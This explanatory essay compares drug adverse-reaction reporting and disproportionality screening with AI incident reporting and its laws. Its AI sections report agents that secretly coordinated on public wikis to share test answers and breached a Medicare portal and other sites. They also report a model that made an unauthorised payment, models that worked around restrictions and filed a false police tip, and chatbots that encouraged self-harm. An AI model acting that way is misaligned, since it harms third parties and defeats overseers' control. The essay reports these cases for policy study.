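Drug companies face much stricter reporting rules than most clinicians. US regulations require a company to report a reaction to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first learning of it if the reaction is both serious and "unexpected", meaning not already covered by the drug's label. SJS/TEN is always serious, so the company must report the first case within 15 days if the label does not mention it. Once the label lists SJS/TEN, the company can include later cases in its periodic reports. In Canada, only industry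 was legally required to report serious reactions until 2019, according to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019).

Companies therefore submit most of the reports. *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* reports that organisations with a legal duty to report supplied 93.6% of Canada's total in one recent year. Mittmann and colleagues found that 91% of US reports in 1996 reached the FDA through the manufacturer. Nearly all of these, however, had started with a health professional or a consumer. Unlike an AI provider with conversation logs, a drug company cannot see its product in use, and its 15 days to report start only when somebody tells it about a case.

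A company has little commercial reason to look for cases of TEN, and it may prefer to blame another drug the patient was taking. But hiding a case is risky once the company's staff know of it. Canada's 2014 drug safety law raised the maximum penalty for makers of unsafe products from C$5,000 to C$5 million, according to RAPS (2015), an association of regulatory professionals. Sending an unnecessary report costs a company much less than withholding an important one, so it will tend to forward even incomplete or doubtful accounts.

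Patients have the most personal interest in finding the cause, but they may not know that a drug was responsible or that they can report it. *Interventions to improve spontaneous adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals* (Paudyal, Al-hamid and colleagues, 2020) says that more than 100 countries accept reports from patients, but awareness is very low. Still, *Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions Associated With Newer‐Generation Antiseizure Medications* found that consumers had filed 33.6% of the SJS reports for these drugs in the FDA's database, though only 13.5% of the TEN reports. Perhaps many patients with TEN were too ill to report, or had died. In Japan's database, health professionals had filed more than 80% of the reports for both conditions.

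### When the reporting fraction changes

If doctors report a constant fraction of cases, the number of reports rises and falls with the number of cases. Suppose a drug causes 200 cases of SJS/TEN a year and doctors report 5% of them, giving 10 reports. If the number of cases doubles, the regulator will receive about 20 reports and may notice the increase, even though 95% of cases still go unreported.

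Suppose the number of cases stays at 200, but a warning letter to doctors raises the reporting fraction to 15%. The regulator receives 30 reports, and the drug appears to have become three times as dangerous. Conversely, if cases double while doctors lose interest and the fraction falls from 10% to 5%, the regulator receives 20 reports in both years and sees no change.

Comparisons between drugs have the same weakness. If doctors report 20% of the cases after a new drug and 5% of those after an old one, the new drug will have four times as many reports even if the two drugs are equally risky and equally used. Reporting a low but stable fraction of cases still delays detection, but it does not create or hide a trend.

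In practice the fraction does change. *Reporting of drug induced depression and fatal and non-fatal suicidal behaviour*, a study of Yellow Card reports, lists a drug's newness, the seriousness of the reaction, safety warnings and bad publicity among the influences on reporting. Pharmacovigilance specialists call the effect of warnings notoriety bias. Mittmann and colleagues cite Spanish and French research in which doctors reported a larger share of reactions when the drug was new or its label did not mention the reaction. The one-in-ten estimate comes largely from drugs that doctors already knew could cause SJS/TEN, so the fraction may well be higher for a new drug, which is encouraging for detecting new causes.

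A fall in reports as a drug ages is poor evidence that the drug has become safer, because once dermatologists know that a drug causes TEN, they see less reason to report another case. A newspaper story can then reverse the decline, and some of the new reports may concern reactions that happened years earlier. Reviewers can partly allow for this by recording when each reaction began and separating reports that arrived before the publicity from those that arrived after it.

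National totals can also change sharply for reasons other than a change in risk. According to the BMJ, British doctors and others sent in about 20,000 reports a year for two decades, except in 2000, when the introduction of a meningitis C vaccine raised the total to 33,152. Part of that increase must reflect the large number of people vaccinated, and it is impossible to tell from the total how much came from people being more willing to report. In Canada, annual reports rose from 22,211 in 2010 to 96,559 in 2019. *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* attributes the rise to several causes, including more products on the market and companies' own patient programmes.

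### Attempts to raise reporting

The best evidence on remedies for underreporting concerns training. Paudyal and colleagues reviewed 28 studies, seven of them randomised trials, and pooled five trials in which clinicians received active instruction, mostly face to face. Those clinicians reported 3.5 times as many reactions as the control groups (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.1). They reported 4.2 times as many serious reactions and 5.2 times as many unexpected ones, which are the most useful for finding new harms.

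In one Portuguese trial, an hour-long visit from a pharmacist raised other pharmacists' reporting almost sixfold over four months, although only community pharmacists reported more. In another, workshops for doctors increased reporting about fourfold over 20 months, while telephone interviews had no significant effect. Two Swedish trials tested reminders, one by email and the other by letter, and neither significantly increased the number of reports.

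If training could raise the reporting fraction for SJS/TEN from 10% to 35%, the chance of receiving at least one report in the earlier example of a million users would rise from 21% to about 55%. But the gains in the trials generally lasted about a year at most. A hospital that trains its staff once will therefore produce a burst of reports followed by a decline, which can be mistaken for a change in risk. The trials also had a high risk of bias in most respects, and staff in the control groups may have heard about the training from colleagues.

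Payments seem to have larger effects, but the evidence is weaker. Reports rose by 855% at a Chinese hospital that combined rewards with penalties, and by 379% at a Saudi hospital with an incentive scheme, but neither study had a control group. In a Swedish experiment, lottery tickets increased reports by 59%. Paudyal and colleagues found only one study on increasing reporting by patients. It examined a publicity campaign in Scotland, which had no significant effect on reporting by the public.

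Since December 2019, Canada has required hospitals to report serious drug reactions to Health Canada, the national regulator, within 30 days of documenting them, according to *Characterizing and Comparing Adverse Drug Events Documented in 2 Spontaneous Reporting Systems*. The Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, quotes the regulator's own evaluation as finding that hospitals' share of all reports rose from 1.3% to 9%.

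Yet many serious events seem to go unreported. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* (Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues, 2024) examined 500 randomly chosen patient records from 2018 to 2021 at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec. It found 302 serious adverse events and no evidence that anyone had reported any of them, before or after the law took effect. The hospital did send in 76 reports during the law's first two years, which is 0.24% of its roughly 32,000 hospitalisations in that period, although the paper prints the figure as 0.002%. At that rate, the 250 records from 2020 and 2021 would contain 0.6 reports on average, so finding none is unsurprising.

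The Quebec study probably overstates underreporting. Lavallée and colleagues counted any harmful medical event in a patient taking a drug unless there was proof of another cause. The most common events were heart problems, and the hospital had many heart patients, so existing illness probably caused many of the events. But even if drugs caused only one in ten of the events, the hospital would have had about 2,000 serious reactions in those two years and reported 76.

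The law also has a gap, as Corinne Hohl, a critic cited by RAPS, pointed out. It requires hospitals to report documented reactions but not to document them. A British Columbia project called ActionADE tries to make documentation worthwhile for clinicians. *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation* describes how they enter a reaction in software that shares it with other parts of the health system and can send it automatically to Health Canada. Such a record could also help prevent cases like those of the two Melbourne patients, who again received a suspected or related antibiotic.

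## Who reports AI incidents, and what they gain or lose by it

A dermatologist who treats a patient with toxic epidermal necrolysis (TEN) is better placed to report the harm than anyone in contact with a consumer AI system. People who see a harm from an AI system may not realise that the system contributed to it, or may have nowhere to report it. Lawmakers have begun to require reports from providers, but mostly of disasters and security failures. If a system injures people one at a time, the injuries could go unreported for years without anyone breaking the law.

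### Users, relatives and clinicians

Someone who is harmed after using a chatbot knows what it wrote and what happened next, but can't see whether the same thing has happened to anyone else. They can complain to the provider, but in most cases it has no duty to pass the complaint on. People in the European Union can also complain to a national authority that a company has broken the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but a chatbot can do harm without its provider breaking the Act. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 American systems for reporting problems with drugs, vaccines, aircraft, cars, computer security and AI. The only one for AI in general was the AI Incident Database, which has no government backing and offers no formal protection to people who report incidents.

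Users also lose privacy when they report an incident. The conversation may be intimate, and a user who wants a suicidal crisis recorded in the database must first make it public.

Some victims of AI incidents never used the AI system. In May 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began using a dormant German wiki to exchange answers to test tasks. According to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam, much as a doctor might treat a rash without asking about medicines. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. The public learned whose agents they were only on 4 September, when four outside researchers published their findings.

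Relatives have stronger reasons to act. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) mentions several widely reported suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots over thousands of messages. A family that finds such messages can sue, and a lawsuit makes the case public. But if the phone stays locked or the user deleted the conversation, only the provider may know what the chatbot wrote.

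Psychiatrists and emergency doctors come closest to the dermatologist's position, because they are independent of the AI provider and see the patient soon after the harm. But nothing about a suicide attempt shows that a chatbot was involved, and doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots as they do about medicines. A doctor who does ask, and suspects a chatbot, has no obvious form to fill in. The FDA accepts voluntary reports about medical devices from health professionals and requires them from manufacturers and hospitals. As of May 2026, however, it had approved no chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and people were using general-purpose chatbots for health questions instead. Doctors also cannot take an identifiable patient's story to a newspaper without the patient's consent.

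For now, AI incident reporting has no equivalent of the independent doctor. Coroners might be the best candidates to report deaths, because they already investigate individual cases and have no stake in the product. They would need to ask about chatbots routinely and have somewhere to send the answers.

### Journalists, researchers and business customers

Journalists report some AI incidents, much as doctors report drug reactions. They are independent of the provider and can force it to respond. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. But newspapers tend to lose interest in a type of harm as cases accumulate. The first suicide linked to a chatbot is a major story and the fourth may get a paragraph, whereas a fourth report of TEN can persuade a regulator to investigate a drug.

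Outside researchers can gain recognition from finding an incident. Within days of the wiki story in 2026, they had identified at least 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents had reached, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*. They could find these sites because the agents had left messages on the open web, whereas a private conversation leaves no public trace.

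Researchers who test a provider's system directly also take a legal risk. Terms of service often prohibit safety research, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites earlier work that found that companies had implicitly threatened to ban independent researchers who demonstrated flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, or legal protection for good-faith research.

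Business customers see more, because a company that builds a health app on a provider's model may have logs of every conversation in it and could notice that the same fault had harmed three people. The company would want the provider to fix the fault, but it has little reason to tell anyone else, since its own name is on the product. Gailmard and colleagues list legal liability, closer regulatory scrutiny, damage to reputation and competitive disadvantage as reasons for silence, and these apply to customers as well as developers. The company can avoid most of these risks by complaining privately to the provider, but then the incident doesn't enter the public record.

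### Employees

A provider's employees may see internal logs and test results, and may know whether managers have decided to tell anyone about them, but they also depend on the provider for their income. Reuters reported that some unnamed OpenAI employees acknowledged they had known about the wiki agents for weeks and said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Nolan writes that OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not cover executives who aren't lawyers.

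On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

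The published accounts do not settle who is right. Either way, other employees may become more cautious about contact with outside evaluators.

Whistleblower laws give employees limited help. Many protect people who report violations of the law, but according to the California report, a company can do something dangerous that violates its own safety policy without breaking any law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects some employees who warn of catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, but it might not protect an employee who reports noticing a dozen similar suicides in the logs.

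### What providers disclosed in 2026

Providers can see far more than anyone else. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has used AI models to search real conversations for user responses suggesting that a chatbot has done something wrong. This is a form of active surveillance, which means planning a search for cases instead of waiting for reports.

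Mengesha and colleagues illustrate how much estimates of harm can depend on what the provider knows. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Twelve entries matched, and the estimated number of harmful conversations ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. Six entries concerned individual people and three concerned safety tests, so almost all of that total must come from the other three, which described many cases at once. One of those three relied on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

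In September 2026, after the wiki story, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' or users' intentions. By mid-October it had posted 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment on 26 June, which OpenAI discovered in September. In another, an internal model bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

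One of OpenAI's agents also broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament allow an unusually exact timeline, which Information Age sets out in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
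| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date, after a retrospective review | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard of the breach by about this date | 92 |

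OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay, because these deadlines normally run from the day the company learns of an incident. US drug companies have 15 days to report a serious, unexpected reaction, and under the same rule OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August. After OpenAI reported the breach, another nine days passed within the Australian government, partly because the email went to a general inbox. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

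Anthropic published a comparable account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

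Both companies deserve credit for publishing incidents that outsiders might never have found. But OpenAI set up its disclosure page only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and it had kept quiet about the wiki until others exposed it. Voluntary disclosure also makes the more open company look worse, because a provider that publishes 19 cases attracts press coverage that it would have avoided by never searching its logs.

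These cases are better evidence about providers' incentives than about harm to users. They mostly concern models in training, testing or internal use, and the main victims were websites and organisations. OpenAI's framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. It might not cover a chatbot that gave a suicidal user a harmful answer.

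### Legal duties to report

Four sets of rules matter most as of December 2026. The table is based on the texts of the laws and the summary by Mengesha and colleagues. The New York threshold and deadline are from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, and in some cases the organisations using them | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Not required |
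| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Not required |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable kind | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches and losses of control | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Not required for individual reports |
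| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Not required |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could reveal whether a company looks for incidents at all, which a duty to report known incidents cannot do.

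Article 73 has had little effect so far. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. The deadlines Nolan gives for Article 55, 15 days in general and two days for the most severe incidents, appear in a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance with the Act.

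The EU AI Act also does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report under Article 55, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the German wiki, but filed no formal report on a security incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree over whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

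These laws are poorly suited to rare harms to individuals. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and seriously injures 1,000 of them each year. That is one in a million, about the annual rate of SJS/TEN in the general population. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A thousand injuries in separate conversations would not meet that definition. The law can cover a single death if a developer loses control of its model, but a chatbot that gives a bad answer in an ordinary conversation is probably not out of control in the law's sense.

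The European definition suits such harms better because it includes a single death or serious injury. Article 73 requires a provider to report a death even if it only suspects that its system was the cause, much as a doctor reports a suspected drug reaction. But most general-purpose chatbots are not on the high-risk list, so a user's injury is most likely to be reported under Article 55, whose threshold is unclear. The provider would also have to learn of the injury. Lesser harms, such as a wrongly closed account or a temporary mental health crisis, will usually fall outside both articles. Mengesha and colleagues think the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

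For a US drug company, by contrast, a single case of SJS/TEN that the drug's label does not cover is enough.

### The case for government reporting

Gailmard and colleagues want governments to collect reports on AI much as the FDA does for drugs. Their main argument is that developers know more than regulators about how their products fail, and that testing before release cannot reveal every failure of a general-purpose system. A reporting system lets a regulator learn of harms it did not think to ask about. It also gives the regulator facts about particular events, whereas a company's periodic risk disclosures contain the company's own assessment.

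*The California Report* makes nearly the same proposal, but Gailmard, Spence and Daniel Ho worked on both, so the two should not count as independent endorsements. In both, developers would have to report a short list of severe events, and users could report anything else voluntarily. Agencies would pass each report to the one that already regulates the area, such as the FDA for medical devices, and would revise the list as they learned more. *The California Report* would also let a developer earn exemptions from mandatory reporting by doing enough testing before release and publishing a summary of the results.

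Protection for reporters is central to the plan. Gailmard and colleagues suggest sparing companies punishment if they report promptly and openly and have not been wilfully negligent. They would also allow anonymous or confidential reports and reward participants with access to pooled data from the rest of the industry. They take much of this from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots report dangerous mistakes, including their own. NASA receives the reports and releases them only in anonymous form. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, gives reporters immunity from that penalty.

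The aviation system suits AI employees better than AI providers. A pilot who reports a near-collision might be on the next aircraft to have one. The California report says that reporting works best for risks that reporters and regulators both want to reduce. A provider does not share a suicidal user's danger, but it does have an interest in preventing cyberattacks by AI agents. Voluntary reporting may therefore work much better for such attacks, the kind of incident that dominated the news in 2026, than for rare injuries to users.

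Critics of voluntary reporting want it to be mandatory. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered the OpenAI incidents, and he proposed expanding those laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that AI companies should not be the ones to decide whether to disclose such events. OpenAI also says that the industry lacks a standard and that it is "past time" to define one, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

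### Objections to a reporting duty

One objection to a broad reporting duty is that it would bury regulators in useless reports. Gailmard and colleagues accept this, so they would begin with high-severity events that pose a clear public or systemic risk. If ten in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 100,000 of a chatbot's billion users would die by suicide annually even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Requiring a report on every such death would give regulators a huge number of reports about deaths the chatbot did not cause.

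But a list limited to public or systemic risks would exclude the rare individual injuries that drug reporting is good at finding. Drug companies file urgent reports when a suspected reaction is both serious and unexpected, and the same test could work for AI. It would produce fewer reports and miss fewer harms than a rule based only on deaths or only on catastrophes.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies than for governments. A company pays only when it has something to report, and most large providers already keep the relevant logs. A government must pay people to read the reports and investigate some of them. The California report cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory reports of cyber incidents, and argues that the benefits probably far exceed this. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10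 million in 2024. If a government required companies to report incidents but didn't pay for reviewers, nobody would read the reports. OpenAI's email took nine days to reach senior officials in Canberra, which suggests that governments also need to decide in advance where reports should go.

Companies also worry that a report will be used as evidence against them in court. US drug regulations partly address this by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the reaction. A safe harbour would protect companies further. But if it blocked private lawsuits as well as government penalties, relatives could lose their best means of obtaining the conversation logs, and the public would lose one of the few ways it now learns about individual cases.

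Penalties can encourage or discourage reporting, depending on what triggers them. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government announced plans for an AI regulator that could fine companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. A government review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. The fine would give companies a reason to report, but the risk of a criminal charge over the incident itself would give them a reason to keep quiet, particularly about a doubtful case that nobody else is likely to discover. As with drugs, withholding a doubtful case would have to be riskier for the company than reporting it.

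Companies' concern about trade secrets seems the easiest objection to answer. A useful report on an injured user would give the product, the version, the date, what the user and the chatbot wrote, and what happened next, none of which reveals how the company trained the model. The California report recommends that governments keep proprietary details confidential and share anonymised findings with other developers. The user's privacy is harder to protect, because the conversation is often the main evidence and may identify the person even without a name. Like a drug report, an AI report could omit the name and begin with a short summary. Investigators would receive the full conversation only if they asked for it.

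## Statistical screening of report databases

Drug regulators receive more reports than their staff can read closely, so they use software to pick out the combinations of drug and reaction that most deserve attention. The software compares the share of a drug's reports that involve SJS/TEN with the share for all other drugs, because report databases don't contain the number of people who took each drug, which is needed to calculate reports per user. If SJS/TEN accounts for 1.2% of the reports on one drug and 0.2% of the reports on all the others, reviewers have a reason to look at that drug.

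Specialists call such an imbalance disproportionality. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the 1970s and its first use to 1992. Routine screening began in the late 1990s.

### The two-by-two table

The software sorts every case by whether it involves the drug and whether it involves the reaction. Candore, Monzon and colleagues, in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*, set out this classification as EMA staff use it. It gives a table with four cells, here filled with invented numbers:

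| | SJS/TEN | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 12 | b = 988 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 997,000 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,012 | 997,988 | 1,000,000 |

Overall, about one in 500 reports in the table involves SJS/TEN. This is realistic, since the share in the FDA's database was about one in 575 between 2004 and 2021.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of SJS/TEN among the drug's reports with its share among all other reports:

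PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (12 / 1,000) / (2,000 / 999,000) = 6.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, and for a rare reaction it is nearly the same:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (12 × 997,000) / (988 × 2,000) = 6.05

The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports one would expect if the drug and the reaction had nothing to do with each other. The drug has 0.1% of all reports, so it should have 0.1% of the 2,012 SJS/TEN reports, which is about 2.0. The IC compares this with the 12 observed, on a scale where each extra point doubles the ratio:

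IC = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂ (12.5 / 2.5) = 2.3

The number of users cancels out in these calculations. If twice as many people took the drug, its SJS/TEN reports and its other reports would both roughly double, and the share would stay at 1.2%. The share also stays the same if doctors become less willing to report any reaction to the drug. The ROR also cancels out a preference for reporting some reactions over others, as long as that preference is the same for every drug. It can't cancel out a change in reporting that is specific to one drug and one reaction, such as one caused by a warning letter about SJS/TEN in users of this drug.

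### Shrinkage and thresholds

Ratios based on one or two reports are unreliable. If the expected number of reports is 0.01 and one arrives, the observed-to-expected ratio is 100, and a database covering thousands of drugs and thousands of reactions will contain many such coincidences. The IC formula adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts, which pulls these extreme ratios towards one, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. The ratio of 100 becomes 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9, while the ratio for the 12 reports in the table falls only from 6.0 to 5.0.

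The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) pulls each combination's ratio toward a starting estimate, with a strength calculated from the database itself. The software assumes that the number of reports of each combination follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ × E, where E is the expected number and λ is the true ratio. It then estimates how λ varies across the database using a mixture of two gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. This mixture is the starting estimate for every combination, and the software updates it with the combination's own reports. The EBGM is the geometric mean of the updated distribution of λ. It stays close to the starting estimate for a combination with one report, but is close to the raw ratio for a combination with hundreds.

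Most organisations require the lower end of the uncertainty range, and often the number of reports too, to pass a threshold. The new drug in the table passes easily:

| Measure | Common threshold | Result for the new drug |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 6.0, with a chi-squared statistic of 45 and 12 reports |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, usually with at least 3 or 5 reports | Lower limit 3.4 |
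| IC | Lower 95% limit (IC025) above 0 | Lower limit 1.4 |
| EBGM | Lower 5% limit (EB05) of at least 2 | Requires the whole database |

It takes at least three reports to raise the lower limit of the IC above zero, however small the expected number. This minimum is close to the threshold that the Poisson calculation gave for a drug with a known number of users.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) states that the choice of measure matters less than the choice of threshold. It recommends reducing false alarms by requiring more reports, because requiring a higher ratio would miss real reactions whose relative risk is modest. This is sensible for most reactions, but for SJS/TEN, requiring five reports instead of three could mean waiting until millions more people had taken the drug.

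Screening of this kind finds many reactions early. Among 405 important reactions that European regulators added to drug labels between 2003 and 2007, PRR screening would have flagged 54% of them before the regulators began to investigate.

### Why the ratios are not risks

People who take a drug without having a problem hardly ever appear in the database. If 12 of a drug's 1,000 reports are of SJS/TEN, the other 988 also come from people who had a problem, so the reports do not show that 1.2% of the drug's users develop the disease.

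The PRR also depends on how many reports of other side effects a drug has, so a PRR of 6 does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk by six. Suppose nurses in the manufacturer's patient support programme send in 9,000 reports of headaches and missed doses. The drug now has 12 SJS/TEN reports among 10,000, and its PRR falls from 6.0 to 0.6, although nobody's risk of SJS/TEN has changed. For the same reason, a drug with few other side effects will have a higher PRR than a drug with the same SJS/TEN risk and many other side effects.

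Fusaroli and colleagues therefore treat the ratio only as a sign of a possible causal link, even after statistical adjustment. The European Medicines Agency cites research in which these ratios correlated with the relative risks from epidemiological studies, but a correlation across many drugs is little help in estimating the risk of a particular one.

### What screening has found for SJS/TEN

Papay, Yuen and colleagues (2012), in *Spontaneous adverse event reports of Stevens-Johnson syndrome/toxic epidermal necrolysis*, applied the EBGM method to the FDA's reports from 1968 to September 2009. Fifty drugs reached an EB05 of at least 2. The researchers compared these results with those of EuroSCAR, a European study that had compared the medicines taken by patients with and without severe skin reactions. Of the drugs that EuroSCAR had found highly suspect, only meloxicam, an oxicam painkiller,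 failed to reach the threshold in the American reports, with an EB05 of 0.734.

This agreement between two very different kinds of data is impressive but partly circular, because American doctors already suspected many of these drugs and are more likely to report TEN in a patient taking a drug they suspect. Meloxicam is a worrying exception. It can cause SJS/TEN, but software that relied on this threshold alone would have missed it. Perhaps meloxicam had so many reports of other problems that its SJS/TEN reports did not stand out.

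Ibuprofen poses the opposite problem. *Association between Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis with ibuprofen* (Fletcher, Ryan and Bunker, 2023) examined serious and fatal reports in the British Yellow Card scheme from 1998 to October 2023. Of 10,802 reports on ibuprofen, 36 were of SJS and 31 of TEN, compared with about 10 and 7 expected from the rest of the database. The PRR was 3.73 for SJS (95% confidence interval 2.68 to 5.18) and 4.49 for TEN (3.15 to 6.41). The paper describes the database total of 1,994,967 as reactions but the ibuprofen total as reports. One report can list several reactions, so if the units do differ, both ratios are too high.

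Even correct ratios would not show that ibuprofen causes the disease. SJS/TEN begins with fever and aches, for which people take ibuprofen, so they may be taking the drug because the disease has already begun. Fletcher and colleagues also reviewed 23 published cases and judged the link doubtful in most of them. They still think their findings tend to implicate ibuprofen. Its use for early symptoms seems at least as good an explanation, and the ratios can't distinguish between the two.

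Several studies have screened narrower groups of drugs or patients. *Spontaneous reporting of Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis* (2015) found 84 reports of SJS and 80 of TEN in the Spanish national database among users of nine epilepsy drugs, and its results supported links with phenytoin, carbamazepine, phenobarbital and valproate. In *Emerging causes of anticancer therapies−induced Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis* (2025), Liu, Song and colleagues calculated RORs for cancer drugs from FDA reports between January 2004 and September 2024. They chose this method because population studies offered little evidence on current cancer treatments. Screening is probably most useful when a drug is too new or has too few users for better methods.

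Coding can also hide cases. MedDRA has separate terms for SJS and TEN, so four reports on a new drug might be split evenly between them, and neither term would reach a threshold of three. *Pediatric Stevens–Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis* examined 4,402 FDA reports on patients under 18, but excluded cases coded only as "SJS-TEN overlap" from its analysis of drugs because they fitted neither group. The European Medicines Agency suggests treating two terms as synonyms if a doctor seeing a single patient, without a specialist's opinion, might not know which to choose. This is often true of SJS and TEN in the first days of the illness.

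### Masking, bystanders, duplicates and publicity

The expected number depends on the rest of the database, so reports about one drug can hide a problem with another, an effect specialists call masking. If lawsuits over an old drug bring in 8,000 extra reports of SJS/TEN, the expected number for the new drug rises from 2.0 to 9.9. Its PRR then falls from 6.0 to 1.2, and its 12 reports no longer look unusual.

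Masking can delay detection by years. Fusaroli and colleagues looked in VigiBase for reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, in users of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Cholesterol-lowering statins are a known cause and account for 43% of all rhabdomyolysis reports. Venlafaxine first stood out in 2010 with the statin reports included. Removing them brought that date forward to 2003, with 14 reports against 6 expected. A new cause of SJS/TEN likewise has to stand out against allopurinol, carbamazepine and other well-known causes. Analysts can recalculate without the reports on those drugs, but they have to know which drugs to exclude.

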